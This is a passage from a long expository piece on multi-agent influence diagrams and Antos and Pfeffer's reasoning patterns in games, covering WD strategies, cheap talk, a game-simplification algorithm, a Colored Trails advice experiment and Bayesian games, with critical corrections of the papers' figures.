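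WD strategies exclude this equilibrium. Ability doesn't affect the applicant's payoff, so able applicants have to buy certificates at the same rate as everyone else. A certificate holder is then able with probability 0.4, so the employer hires nobody and nobody buys a certificate. Neither agent is worse off on average, because both also expect 0 in the informative equilibrium, where applicants spend the full value of the jobs on certificates.

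The diagram has three of the four signalling paths and lacks the one from Ability to U_A. The example doesn't strictly contradict the first theorem, because the applicant expects 0 either way and so isn't motivated, and buying the certificate has a direct effect anyway. But that effect is a loss of 1, and the patterns don't explain why anyone would accept it, since they leave out the influence on the employer's beliefs.

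### Honest advice from an indifferent adviser

Economists study equilibria like this in the literature on cheap talk by senders whose preferences don't depend on the facts. In some of these games, the equilibrium that WD excludes is much better for both agents than any it allows.

Suppose a shop assistant (agent A) earns a commission of 1 for selling either of two phones, X and Y. Only one phone suits the customer (agent B). Each is equally likely to be the right one, and only the assistant knows which it is. The assistant can recommend a phone or say nothing. The customer gains 2 from buying the right phone and loses 3 from buying the wrong one. Without advice, the expected payoff from buying is ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, so the customer doesn't buy a phone.

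If the assistant always recommends the right phone, the customer buys it and gains 2, and the assistant earns 1. The assistant would earn no more by lying, so this is an equilibrium. The assistant's decision is motivated, because recommending a phone earns 1 and saying nothing earns 0. But none of the four patterns holds for it, because a recommendation has no direct effect and doesn't change what the phones are worth to the customer, and the assistant doesn't care which phone is right. The completeness theorem therefore fails here without its assumption that agents play WD strategies. Under that assumption, the recommendation can't depend on which phone suits the customer, so the customer ignores it and both agents get 0.

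The commissions don't have to be equal. Suppose the assistant earns 2 on X and 1 on Y. If the customer buys X only half the time when the assistant recommends it, either recommendation earns the assistant an average of 1, and the assistant has no reason to push X. The assistant is then indifferent, and recommends X whenever it is right and also two-thirds of the time when Y is right. A recommended X is right with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6, so the customer expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 from buying it. The customer is therefore willing to buy it half the time, just as the employer was willing to hire half of the certificate-holders. A recommendation of Y is always right. On average the customer gains 1/3, which is less than with equal commissions but more than without advice.

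*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, 2010) showed how widely such advice is possible. Suppose the facts have two dimensions, such as the quality of each phone, and that A's payoff depends only on B's estimate of them and varies continuously with it. The possible facts are then points on a plane, which a straight line can divide in two. A reports which side the facts are on, and B forms an estimate from that report. Suppose A prefers to send the first message. If the line is rotated half a turn about a fixed point, the two sides change places, so A now prefers the second message. At some angle in between, A must be indifferent, and can then report the correct side.

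In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid (2020) worked out how much A can gain from this kind of talk. Like the method Kamenica and Gentzkow used for the prosecutor, theirs plots A's payoff against B's belief and draws a curve above the plot. But their curve only has to be quasiconcave, meaning that between any two of its points it never falls below the lower one.

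With commissions of 2 and 1, the assistant gets 1 if the customer's probability for X is at most 0.4, nothing if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 2 if it is at least 0.6. The lowest quasiconcave curve fills the gap in the middle by raising it from 0 to 1, which is what the assistant earns in the equilibrium above. If the assistant could commit to the same pattern of recommendations, the customer would no longer need to turn down half of the recommended Xs, and the assistant would earn 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 1.83. The prosecutor's payoff never falls as the judge becomes more confident of guilt, so it has no gap to fill, and the prosecutor can't gain from talk without commitment.

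WD strategies rule out all of these equilibria, because each one requires A to choose its message based on facts that make no difference to A.

### Whether agents should ignore what doesn't matter to them

The best argument for the restriction is that the equilibria it removes tend to depend on exact ties. In the certificate game, the able and the others have to buy at different rates although they have identical reasons for buying. Suppose the cost varies between applicants, from 0.9 to 1.1, for reasons unrelated to ability. Each applicant then buys if their own cost is below what they expect from the employer. The able and the others buy at the same rate, so the certificate stops being informative. John Harsanyi proposed tests of this kind in 1973 to make sense of randomised strategies. The poker equilibrium passes because players with bad cards can bluff or not depending on whether they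 enjoy it, while those with good cards still have a separate reason to raise.

A slight difference that does depend on ability can have the opposite effect:

| Cost to able applicants | Cost to the others | Can the certificate be informative? | Do WD strategies allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.1 | 1 | No | – |
| 0.9 to 1.1, unrelated to ability | 0.9 to 1.1, unrelated to ability | No | – |

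In the second row, everyone can behave as they do when costs are equal. The employer hires half of the certificate-holders, able applicants gain 0.1 by buying a certificate, and the others are indifferent. Ability now matters to the applicant, and the signalling pattern is complete.

One can defend the honest shop assistant in the same way. Most people would rather not lie to a customer for no reason. If the assistant has even a faint preference for honesty, the truth affects the assistant's payoff, and the diagram should have an arrow to show it. Signalling then explains the honest advice, and WD strategies allow it. But if the assistant also has a stronger private preference for selling one of the phones, the advice will follow that preference instead. An analyst who leaves out the arrow is claiming that the assistant has no preference for honesty, however weak, and may not have meant to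 claim that.

Milch and Koller were surprised to find that removing ignorable information can eliminate the equilibrium that is best for everybody. In their example, a film star wants to eat at whichever of two restaurants has the better food, and a robot wants only to eat where the star does. The robot knows which food is better, and the star sees where the robot goes before choosing. Both do best if the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. But the robot would do just as well by picking a restaurant at random, as long as the star still followed. Its information about the food is therefore ignorable, but once the robot ignores it, the star has no reason to follow.

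They trace the problem to the definition of ignorable, which depends on whether the robot would do worse by ignoring the food while the star's strategy stayed the same. They suggest testing instead whether *anyone* would care if the robot ignored it, and leave the details to future work. The star would care, so this test would keep the good equilibrium. It would also keep the shop assistant's honest advice, but it would readmit the employer who hires by tie colour, because the candidate in the blue tie would care if the employer stopped. Pfeffer and Gal's theorem would then no longer hold. It is hard to see how a test could keep all the useful equilibria that depend on indifference and exclude all the arbitrary ones, since in each of them an agent uses information that it could ignore without doing worse.

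The restriction is also an assumption about behaviour. In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer find it reasonable for computer agents but doubt that it holds for people, who may respond to signals that have no bearing on their own payoffs. They planned to test this by experiment. This matters even to an agent that plays only WD strategies, because the theorem assumes that every agent does. For example, a candidate who knows that an employer favours blue ties should wear one, even if none of the four patterns explains that choice.

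## Finding the patterns by algorithm

The hiring game is easy to check for patterns by eye, but a game with dozens of decisions needs an algorithm. Antos and Pfeffer published one in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, mainly to shrink games before solving them. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues showed that finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also quickly solve a whole class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If agents play WD strategies, an agent has no reason to prefer one action over another at a decision that is in no pattern, so a solver can leave that decision out.

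### Testing decisions and cutting arrows

The algorithm gets round the circularity in the definitions by treating every decision as effective until it fails the tests. It then repeats these steps:

1. Test each decision for direct effect, manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying, stopping at the first pattern that holds.
2. If none holds, replace the decision with a chance node at which every action is equally likely, and delete the arrows into it. Go through the remaining decisions again until a full round changes nothing.
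3. Delete the information arcs that no agent needs.
4. Return to the first step if anything has changed.

One removal can lead to others. Suppose a charity's board sets the bonus that its manager earns per unit of output. The manager sees the bonus and sets a worker's wage, and the worker sees the wage and chooses how hard to work. A donor pays for everything, so the board cares only about output and the manager only about the bonus. The worker gets the same wage however hard they work, and doesn't mind working.

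The board's and the manager's decisions both pass the test for manipulation at first. The worker's decision fits no pattern, because it doesn't affect the worker's payoff and nobody acts after it. The algorithm makes it random and cuts the arrow from the wage to the effort. The manager can then no longer affect output, so the wage fits no pattern either, and the board has nothing to gain from the bonus.

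If the algorithm tests the board first and the worker last, the first round removes only the worker's decision and the second removes the other two. If it tests them in the reverse order, one round removes all three.

Giving every action the same probability is a convention, and it can affect what other agents get. For example, the principal pays a flat wage of 1 to a worker who doesn't mind effort, and effort is worth 5 to the principal. The principal gets 4 if the worker always makes the effort and −1 if the worker never does. Both are equilibria, since the worker is indifferent. The algorithm keeps only the equilibrium in which the worker makes the effort half the time and the principal gets 1.5 on average.

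### Pruning information arcs

The third step uses the d-separation test for ignorable information from Milch and Koller, who describe two ways to apply it. The more obvious way is to delete ignorable arcs step by step until none is left, but this can stop too early. In one of their examples, a film star wants to avoid a robot that wants to dine with him. Both can see which of two restaurants has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. Neither can ignore the sign while the other might be using it, so neither arc is ignorable on its own. Deleting both arcs is safe, because neither agent gains by using the sign once the other ignores it.

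The second way starts by deleting every information arc. It then restores an arc only if the agent could use the information, given the arcs restored so far, and stops when no more arcs qualify.

The second method can leave far fewer arcs than stepwise deletion. Milch and Koller change the road game so that each owner sees every plot to the north, on both sides of the road, and how suitable their own land is for each kind of building. An owner in the tenth row then observes 19 variables with three possible values each, so a full decision rule has to cover 3 to the power 19, or about 1.2 billion, combinations. Stepwise deletion removes no arcs, because each owner wants to predict what the neighbour across the road will build, and that neighbour sees the same plots. The second method restores only the arcs from the owner's own land and the two plots immediately to the north, which leaves 27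 combinations.

Antos and Pfeffer's pruning routine is of the second kind. As printed, it reports a change whenever it restores an arc, but it should report one whenever it newly leaves an arc out. The main loop would therefore never end on a game with a useful information arc, and anyone who programs the routine has to correct this.

Milch and Koller's guarantee that pruning is safe requires sufficient recall. Antos and Pfeffer don't mention this condition in their theorem, but their algorithm needs it. Suppose the film star has to choose a restaurant again a week later and won't remember where he went the first time. He mainly wants to avoid the robot on the first night, but he also slightly prefers to go to the same place both times. Unlike the robot, he knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team.

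Knowing who the sponsor is helps him on one night only if he also uses that knowledge on the other, so the second method restores neither arc. In the pruned game he chooses at random on both nights. In the original game he could do better by going to the sponsor's restaurant both nights, which the robot still couldn't predict.

### A card game with three players

Antos and Pfeffer's main example adds a third player, C, to the card game in which A always wants B to guess high. C also sees the card and predicts what B will guess. B sees both A's message and C's prediction before guessing. C wins $10 if the prediction matches B's guess, and the other payoffs stay the same.

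Antos and Pfeffer describe the run in this order:

- A's message fits no pattern, because the card doesn't affect what A wants B to guess. The algorithm makes the message random and deletes the arc from the card to A.
- C no longer needs to know the card. Before, the card might have affected A's message and so B's guess, which C is trying to predict. With a random message, the card can affect C's payoff only through C's own prediction, so the algorithm prunes the arc from the card to C.
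- B can now ignore both of the others, since neither the message nor the prediction carries any information about the card. The algorithm prunes both arcs into B's decision.

The first step doesn't follow from the conditions for signalling. As long as C can see the card and B can see C's prediction, the path card → C's prediction → B's guess → A's payoff avoids A's decision. The card therefore matters to A in the sense that signalling requires, and A's message passes the test. The test as printed misses this only because it starts the back-door path in the wrong place.

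Correcting the test doesn't change the final result, but the result then depends mostly on the pruning step. Once all four information arcs are deleted, none is worth restoring. A's message no longer reaches anybody, so the algorithm removes it in the next round. Stepwise deletion would keep all four arcs, because each is useful as long as the others remain.

The simplified game splits into two small ones. B guesses a card without any information, which takes a tree of 9 leaves (three cards and three guesses). C then predicts B's guess, which takes another tree of 9 leaves. Antos and Pfeffer count 27 leaves in the original tree, one for each combination of A's, B's and C's choices. With n players like C, they count one tree of 3^(n+2) leaves before simplification and n + 1 trees of 9 leaves after.

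Their count of the original tree leaves out the card, although B's small tree includes it. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, Antos and Pfeffer include the card in both, which makes the original tree three times as large:

| Players like C | Leaves in the original tree, without the card | With the card | Total leaves after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 81 | 18 |
| 5 | 2,187 | 6,561 | 54 |
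| 10 | 531,441 | 1,594,323 | 99 |

### Order and running time

Antos and Pfeffer argue that the order in which the algorithm tests decisions doesn't affect the result, because deleting an arrow can end a pattern but can't create one. A decision that fails every test now will therefore still fail after other deletions. They make the same argument for pruning, since an information arc that is useless now should stay useless as the graph shrinks. Neither step adds an arrow to the graph, so the process has to end.

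The claim is false for some arrows. If the company in the hiring game could observe temperament, the worker would have nothing to signal, so deleting the arrow from Temperament to Hire would create the signalling pattern.

The algorithm never deletes this arc, because temperament matters to the company's payoff. More generally, if one of B's observations blocks a path to B's payoff, there is usually an open path from that observation to the payoff, so pruning keeps the arc. Antos and Pfeffer's proof needs this extra step because it assumes that an agent's observations stay the same as the algorithm deletes information arcs.

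They also show that the running time is at most proportional to D²N²E, where D is the number of decisions, N the number of nodes and E the number of arrows. The slowest part is checking whether an agent's information blocks a path at some node. One such check takes about E steps, because it may have to search the whole graph. There are about DN sets of information to consider, since each consists of one decision's parents with at most one left out. Each set may need checking at any of the N nodes. If the algorithm stores the answers so that it never repeats a check, one round takes at most about

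DN × N × E = DN²E

steps. The number of rounds is at most proportional to D, because the algorithm stops after two consecutive rounds that remove no decision. Multiplying the two gives D²N²E.

Doubling the number of decisions, nodes and arrows in a game multiplies the bound by 32. In a tree with three options at every step, doubling the number of steps squares the number of leaves. For example, a tree with 20 steps has about 3.5 billion leaves, and one with 40 steps has about 12 billion billion.

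Antos and Pfeffer expect the algorithm to run much faster in practice than the bound. The algorithm tests for signalling, the pattern that takes the most computation to find, only when a decision has neither direct effect nor manipulation, and they think most patterns in real games are of those two kinds.

### Equilibria that simplification removes

A solver that simplifies a game first may miss some of its equilibria. Antos and Pfeffer illustrate this in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* with different payoffs for the card game. A gets $10, $5 or $1 for a guess of high, medium or low, B wins $30 for a correct guess, and C wins $30 for choosing a value other than B's guess.

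In the equilibrium the paper discusses, A always announces a high card, B always believes it, and C picks medium or low at random. The reported average payoffs for A, B and C are 10, 10 and 20, compared with 17/3, 10 and 20 if all three choose at random in the simplified game. The simplification therefore loses an equilibrium that is better for A and no worse for B or C.

Two of these figures don't match the stated payoffs. The average of 10, 5 and 1 is 16/3, whereas 17/3 would be right for the first version of the game, where A gets $2 for a low guess. In the lost equilibrium, C's choice always differs from B's guess, so C should get 30 instead of 20. With the corrections, the lost equilibrium is better for both A and C.

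But B doesn't have to guess at random in the simplified game. Without information, every guess is right one time in three, so B can always guess high and C can always choose medium. These choices give the same payoffs as the equilibrium that Antos and Pfeffer describe as lost, even though simplification removes B's trust in A's message.

Other equilibria have outcomes that the simplified game can't reproduce. In one, C chooses medium when the card is high, low when it is medium, and high when it is low. B can then work out the card from C's choice, so B always guesses correctly. Whatever C chooses, the choice will differ from B's guess, so C has no reason to change.

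| What happens | A | B | C | Possible after simplification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A announces high and B believes it | 10 | 10 | 30 | No |
| B always guesses high, C always chooses medium | 10 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Everybody chooses at random | 16/3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| B works out the card from C's choice | 16/3 | 30 | 30 | No |

B can never average more than 10 in the simplified game, because B cannot learn about the card. The first version of the game has a similar equilibrium, in which C predicts the card's true value and B copies it, so both win every time. C helps B only because C is indifferent, like the robot that leads the film star to the better restaurant.

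### Whose strategy an agent needs to know

Koller and Milch's earlier method for speeding up the search for an equilibrium uses a relevance graph. Its nodes are the game's decisions, and an arrow joins two of them when one strategically relies on the other. To test whether a decision D relies on another decision D′, Fox and colleagues add an extra parent to D′ to represent the unknown rule used there. D relies on D′ if, given D and what its agent observes, an open path leads from this parent to one of the agent's payoffs that D can affect.

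The graph shows which decisions a solver has to handle together. If the worker doesn't need to know how the principal sets the rate, the solver can work out the worker's decision first and then the principal's. Decisions that rely on each other in a cycle have to be solved together in a single tree. Koller and Milch split the road game into parts this way.

A relevance graph doesn't show whether an agent has any reason to care about its decision. The candidate choosing a tie for an interview relies on the employer's decision, because an employer might hire by tie colour, but the choice fits none of the four patterns. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella relies on nobody, but the decision has a direct effect.

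The two methods work well together. In the original card game, each of the three players relies on both others, so the relevance graph alone can't split the game. After simplification, only C relies on anyone, so one can solve B's decision first and then C's. Milch and Koller prove that their pruning never adds an arrow to the relevance graph, with or without sufficient recall, so it can't make the groups of decisions larger.

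### When the algorithm saves little

The second step can remove only decisions without a direct effect. In the hiring game, the certificate game and the piece-rate game, every decision affects its own agent's payoff directly, so all of them stay. Pruning can still remove arcs. For instance, if the certificate costs everybody the same, ability no longer affects the applicant's payoff, so the algorithm deletes the arc from ability to the applicant's decision and then the arc from the certificate to the employer's decision.

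The algorithm uses only the diagram's arrows, not the sizes of the payoffs, so a tiny payoff can prevent a large reduction in the size of the game tree. If A in the first card game gets an extra cent for telling the truth, the diagram needs arrows from the card and from A's message to A's payoff. A's message then has a direct effect, and A has a use for the card. B may learn something from A, so C has a use for the card too, and B may learn something from C. The algorithm therefore can't remove any of the information arcs. With ten players like C, the extra cent increases the tree from 99 leaves to more than half a million.

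The relevance graph has the same limitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects separately decide whether to confess, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Neither needs to predict the other's choice, but the graph has arrows in both directions because each suspect's sentence depends on both decisions.

Antos and Pfeffer didn't measure how much their algorithm saves in a typical game, mainly because it is hard to say what a typical game is. They argue that the algorithm is worth running anyway, since it takes very little computation compared with finding an equilibrium. They also expect it to be more useful for large games, where it is harder to see which observations matter.

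A small change, continuing the tests after the first success, lets the algorithm list every pattern in a game. Antos and Pfeffer say this takes time polynomial in the size of the diagram and the number of patterns.

PyCID, the Python library by Fox and colleagues, also has functions for finding reasoning patterns in a MAID and for drawing its relevance graph. Neither their paper nor the package's page mentions a function that carries out the full simplification.

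## The patterns at work in a repeated principal-agent game

In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer listed every pattern in a game where a principal hires the same worker (the "agent") for two tasks, one after the other. For each task, the principal offers a price and the worker chooses high or low effort. Good workers prefer high effort and bad workers prefer low effort, but a higher price makes high effort more attractive. The principal can observe whether the work was adequate or poor, but not the worker's type. The worker has a low, medium or high reputation, which the first result can change. The principal considers the new reputation before making the second offer. A medium reputation is the most likely to change.

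All four decisions have a direct effect on the payoff of whoever makes them. The algorithm also finds these patterns between decisions:

- The principal manipulates the worker in both stages, because a higher price gives the worker more reason to make an effort.
- The worker manipulates the principal. A bad worker can pretend to be good during the first task, gain the principal's trust and get a high price for the second.
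- The worker signals their type through the first task. A good worker wants the principal to recognise this and make a good second offer.
- The principal signals the worker's current reputation through the first price.
- The principal uses the first price to find out the worker's type. A very high price would get high effort from everybody and so reveal little, while a moderate one may separate good workers from bad.

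The algorithm returns only the patterns. Antos and Pfeffer wrote the explanations themselves, and some of these fit the patterns better than others.

### Checking the stories against the paths

A bad worker who pretends to be good is signalling, because the pretence changes what the principal believes. The game also passes the test for manipulation, but for a different reason. The test requires a path from the worker's first effort to any of the principal's payoffs that avoids the second price, and such a path exists because good work on the first task benefits the principal immediately. But this benefit is the same whatever the principal offers next, so it can't affect the second price.

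The least obvious pattern is the principal's signal to the worker about the worker's reputation. Suppose high effort costs the worker 1, and a good second offer is worth 3. If the worker's reputation is medium, high effort raises the chance of a good offer by 60 percentage points, which is worth 1.8. If it is low or high, effort raises the chance by only 10 points, which is worth 0.3, because a low reputation is hard to repair and a high one will probably survive some poor work. A worker who thinks all three are equally likely expects high effort to bring 0.8, which is less than it costs, and so doesn't make it. Antos and Pfeffer conclude that a principal who knows the reputation is medium wants the worker to know it too.

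That explains why the principal would send the signal, but not why the worker would believe it. A principal whose worker has a low or high reputation would also like the worker to think it is medium. If a certain first price suggested a medium reputation, every principal would want to offer it, unless it gave a lower payoff when the reputation was low or high. The graph permits the signal because reputation carries over into the second stage and so matters to the principal, but whether the payoffs differ in this way depends on the numerical values in the model.

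Changing the payoffs can even reverse a story. Suppose half of workers are good, and effort costs good workers 0.5 and bad workers 2.5. The principal pays a rate of 1 or 3 for output worth 6. At a rate of 3, everybody works and the principal gets 3. At a rate of 1, only good workers work, so the principal gets an average of 2.5 but learns the worker's type. In the second stage, a principal who knows the type can pay good workers 1 and bad workers 3, for an average of 4 instead of 3. Offering a rate of 1 in the first stage therefore earns the principal 0.5 less in that stage and 1 more in the second, as long as workers don't look ahead.

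A good worker who does look ahead will refuse the first offer. Working for 1 in both stages yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A good worker who refuses the first offer passes for a bad one, is offered 3 for the second task and gets 2.5. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Antos and Pfeffer's story, good workers want the principal to know that they are good, but here they want to hide it. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases.

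### Advising players with reasons

Antos and Pfeffer then used the patterns to advise people playing a similar game. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, they argue against having a computer adviser recommend a Nash equilibrium instead, because equilibria are often hard to compute, repeated games tend to have many of them, and real opponents may not play any. In rock-paper-scissors tournaments, programs that played the equilibrium strategy finished in the middle of the field. People may also resist advice. Cason and Sharma found in 2007 that subjects were reluctant to follow recommended strategies even when they knew what the other player had been advised to do.

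Antos and Pfeffer's adviser therefore describes what an action is likely to achieve and leaves the player to decide. They tested it on Colored Trails, a computer board game that Barbara Grosz and colleagues designed for research on decision-making. The board has 25 squares in four colours. A worker starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. The worker can move towards it by giving up a chip of the right colour for each square. The principal and the worker each get five random chips and see only their own. The principal can first give the worker any number of chips, and the worker then moves or stays put.

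Half of workers are goal-lovers, who care only about getting close to the goal, and half are chip-lovers, who care only about keeping chips. The principal doesn't know which type the worker is. The scores for each round are:

- Principal: 50 × (chips kept) + 65 × (8 − steps left to the goal)
- Goal-lover: 20 × (8 − steps left to the goal), plus 250 for reaching it
- Chip-lover: 20 × (chips left)

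If nobody does anything, the principal gets 250, a goal-lover 0 and a chip-lover 100. The principal can score at most 620, by giving three chips to a worker who then spends eight to reach the goal. A goal-lover would get 410 in that round.

The colours and chips change every round, but the two players and the worker's type stay the same. After each round there is a 10% chance that the game ends, so it lasts ten rounds on average and neither player can plan backwards from a known last round. The game is hard to solve because the principal has to judge from each move how far the worker is disguising their type, while the worker has to guess how the principal will interpret the move.

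The full diagram is infinite, so Antos and Pfeffer ran the algorithm on four rounds. It found that the principal's transfer has a direct effect, manipulates the worker in the same round, and helps the principal learn the worker's type for the next round. The worker's move has a direct effect and signals their type. The manipulation works only on goal-lovers, who can get further with more chips. A chip-lover gains 20 from each chip without doing anything.

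The list omits the worker's manipulation of the principal, although the paper mentions informally that workers manipulate the principal's beliefs. The test as printed in 2008 would include it, for the same reason as in the two-task game.

### Turning a pattern into points

Each available action has a score for each pattern, which estimates how much the action achieves through that pattern alone. The direct effect score is the player's expected payoff that doesn't come through another player's decision. The manipulation score is how much more the player gains from the other player's response than they would after a reference action, such as transferring nothing. The scores for signalling and revealing-denying measure the gain from changing someone's beliefs.

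As a simplified example, suppose a worker can't move in any round without one chip from the principal. With that chip, a goal-lover would take two steps, while a chip-lover would keep it and stay put. If p is the probability that the worker is a goal-lover, transferring the chip has three scores:

- Direct effect: −50, the value of the chip.
- Manipulation: 2 × 65 × p = 130p.
- Exploration: 0.9 × (130 − 50) × p = 72p. The worker's response shows the principal whether to transfer a chip in the next round, which takes place with probability 0.9.

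The transfer is worthwhile only if p is above 38% without the exploration score, but 25% is enough when that score is included. The exploration score assumes that p is so low that the principal would otherwise transfer nothing. Antos and Pfeffer warn that the scores don't always add up when the patterns share parts of the diagram, though they do add up in this example.

The actual advice also included only the next round's gain from exploration. A worker's type lasts for the whole game, which continues for another nine rounds on average. Including the gains from all these rounds raises the exploration score in the example from 72p to 720p and makes the transfer worthwhile whenever p is above about 6%. The advice therefore undervalues exploration and, for the same reason, the worker's signals.

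A player could ask the adviser about a specific action, such as giving one blue chip and two green ones, but couldn't ask which action was best. The adviser explained the patterns to the principal, gave the current probability that the worker was a goal-lover, and estimated how much the principal would lose by making the transfer, gain from the worker's response and gain from learning the worker's type. Workers saw the score from a proposed move and how many points it might bring in the next round by influencing the principal's beliefs.

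The adviser mostly avoided recommendations, but it did tell chip-lovers to try to spend at least as many chips as they had received, because otherwise the principal would identify them and give them nothing in later rounds.

### Predicting short-sighted players who make mistakes

To calculate the scores, the adviser has to predict how the other player will act. Antos and Pfeffer assume that players think only about the current round and usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. If an action a brings π(a) points, a player chooses it with probability

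Pr(a) = e^(λπ(a)) / Σ_a′ e^(λπ(a′))

where the sum covers all the available actions. This rule is called quantal response, and Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it to game theory in 1995. At λ = 0, players choose completely at random. As λ increases, they choose the best action more and more reliably. Antos and Pfeffer set λ to 0.5 because it matched how people had played in a trial run.

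Because of the randomness, chip-lovers sometimes move, so a single step gives the adviser only weak evidence that the worker is a goal-lover. A perfectly rational, short-sighted chip-lover would never move, so without the randomness a single step would prove it.

How weakly a move signals the worker's type depends on the unit for π, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose a worker can either stay put or take one step, and that a goal-lover gains 20 points by stepping while a chip-lover loses 20. If π is in points, the odds in favour of the better option are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. One step would then raise the probability that the worker is a goal-lover from 50% to 99.995%, the kind of near-certainty that the randomness is meant to avoid. If each unit of π represents 20 points, the odds are only e^0.5 to 1, or about 1.65 to 1, and one step raises the probability to 62%. Antos and Pfeffer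 write that their simulated chip-lovers often move a little, so they presumably rescaled the points.

The principal's adviser assumes that workers are too short-sighted to disguise their type, but the worker's adviser encourages chip-lovers to disguise theirs. When both players have an adviser, the principal's is likely to overestimate how often the worker is a goal-lover.

### The experiment with 18 players

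Antos and Pfeffer tested the advice on 18 people, in one session of ten and another of eight. Half the people in each session could ask for advice throughout. The others couldn't, but knew that some of their opponents could. After each game, the experimenters paired the players again at random, so a principal might become a chip-lover in the next game. They paid everyone real money, based on how each player's scores compared with the average for the same role.

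The paper measures performance in a similar way, dividing a player's average score in each role by everyone's average in that role, then averaging the results over the roles that person played. Players with access to advice averaged 1.19 and the others 0.87, a difference of 37% that Antos and Pfeffer report as statistically significant at the 1% level.

The raw scores give a less consistent picture:

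| Role | Partner | Average score with advice | Average score without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Has advice | 297.5 | 297.5 |
| Principal | Has no advice | 605 | 295 |
| Goal-lover | Has advice | 20.5 | 140 |
| Goal-lover | Has no advice | 60.5 | 60 |
| Chip-lover | Has advice | 130 | 100 |
| Chip-lover | Has no advice | 150 | 130 |

Advised principals did about twice as well as unadvised ones when their partners had no advice, but no better when their partners were also advised. Chip-lovers gained 20 or 30 points from advice, the value of 1 or 1.5 chips. Goal-lovers gained nothing from advice against unadvised principals and did far worse with it against advised ones, averaging 20.5, or about one step per round. This is strange because a goal-lover loses nothing by moving as far as possible.

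The 605 looks wrong as an average. A principal gets exactly 605 by giving two chips to a worker who takes seven steps. Seven steps give a goal-lover 140, which is the average for unadvised goal-lovers with advised principals. But advised principals also played with unadvised chip-lovers, who averaged 100 and so must have used as many chips as they received. Their principals therefore can't have averaged more than 325. Since a principal can get at most 620 in a round, the overall average could be 605 only if almost all the rounds were with goal-lovers. The figure may come from a single game, or leave out the chip-lovers.

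The 37% difference also depends heavily on how many rounds each entry is based on, which the paper doesn't report. If all entries counted equally, the advised players would average 0.96 on the paper's scale and the unadvised 1.04. Giving principals double weight, since every game has one, changes these averages to 1.02 and 0.98. The advantage could still be real if most of the play was in the roles where advice helped, but a few unusual games could also have produced it.

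With nine people in each group, one or two good players could make a large difference. The players' scores weren't independent, because they played against one another and Antos and Pfeffer compared each score with the group's average. They don't say which statistical test they used or whether it accounted for this dependence. Their introduction describes the 37% as the advantage of people who actively used the advice, but the results section compares people who had access to it with people who didn't. This matters because people who choose to ask for advice may already be more careful players.

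Unadvised players scored 11% higher against other unadvised players than against advised ones. Antos and Pfeffer infer that a player is always better off using the advice, whether or not the opponent has it too. But this comparison shows only how the opponent's advice affects a player who has none. The raw scores don't support their claim, since advised principals gained nothing against advised workers, and advised goal-lovers lost. Advice also didn't generally raise the players' combined scores.

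Antos and Pfeffer considered whether something other than the content of the advice could have helped players. Asking for advice might have made them think longer, for example, or the interface might have steered them towards better moves. They noted that the advice appeared as plain text in a pop-up window, and that everybody had the same two minutes, so reading it left less time to decide. This makes the interface an unlikely explanation, but having to propose an action before getting advice could still have improved people's choices.

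It is also unclear which part of the advice helped. Principals got a running estimate of the worker's type, which would be useful without any mention of reasoning patterns, and chip-lovers got a tip about how many chips to spend. An experiment could separate these effects by giving one group only the estimate and another only the explanations.

Antos and Pfeffer call the experiment a first step and don't claim that the method works for every game, though they expect it to extend to others with some effort. In his doctoral thesis, *Deploying Affect-Inspired Mechanisms to Enhance Agent Decision-Making and Communication* (2012), Antos still describes the evidence as coming from a single complex game.

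### Players who disagree about the game itself

The subjects didn't know one another's chips or types, but they all knew the rules and that each type was equally likely. Game theorists call a game with such private information a Bayesian game. They usually assume that the players have a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities and disagrees only because of what they have since learned. In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, Antos and Pfeffer extend the patterns to games without this assumption, since people from different backgrounds may not have had enough shared experience to agree on a prior.

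Without a common prior, a player's reasons to act depend on how they understand the game, including what they think others believe. Suppose the employer in the certificate game wrongly thinks the certificate costs everyone the same, and so ignores it. If the applicants think the employer knows the true costs, the able ones will buy the certificate and lose the 1 it costs them. They have a reason to signal only because they are wrong about what the employer believes.

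Antos and Pfeffer represent such a game as a network of blocks. Each block contains a model of the world and a set of beliefs, and arrows show how the blocks depend on one another. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward later extended MAIDs to agents who disagree about the game and about one another's beliefs, and proved that the new diagrams are equivalent to game trees without a common prior.

The extended patterns are meant to answer questions about a game without solving it. Antos (2011), in *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making*, gives the example of whether one player would want to lie to another. Antos and Pfeffer apply the idea to an intelligence agency, whose members gather information, summarise it and pass it to their superiors. Some members may be "confederates" trying to sabotage the agency, and everyone knows there are either none or exactly two. A loyal member wants to know which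 pairs of members to fear most, and which pairs are most likely to be responsible if a false report turns up at a particular point.

The usual method would be to compute every equilibrium and compare the members' expected behaviour with what they actually did. Antos and Pfeffer suggest looking instead for members whose decisions involve manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying, because a confederate in that position could influence other people's decisions. The patterns also show which information the confederate would have reason to falsify. If the payoffs are known, an analyst can estimate how much the confederate would gain by falsifying it.

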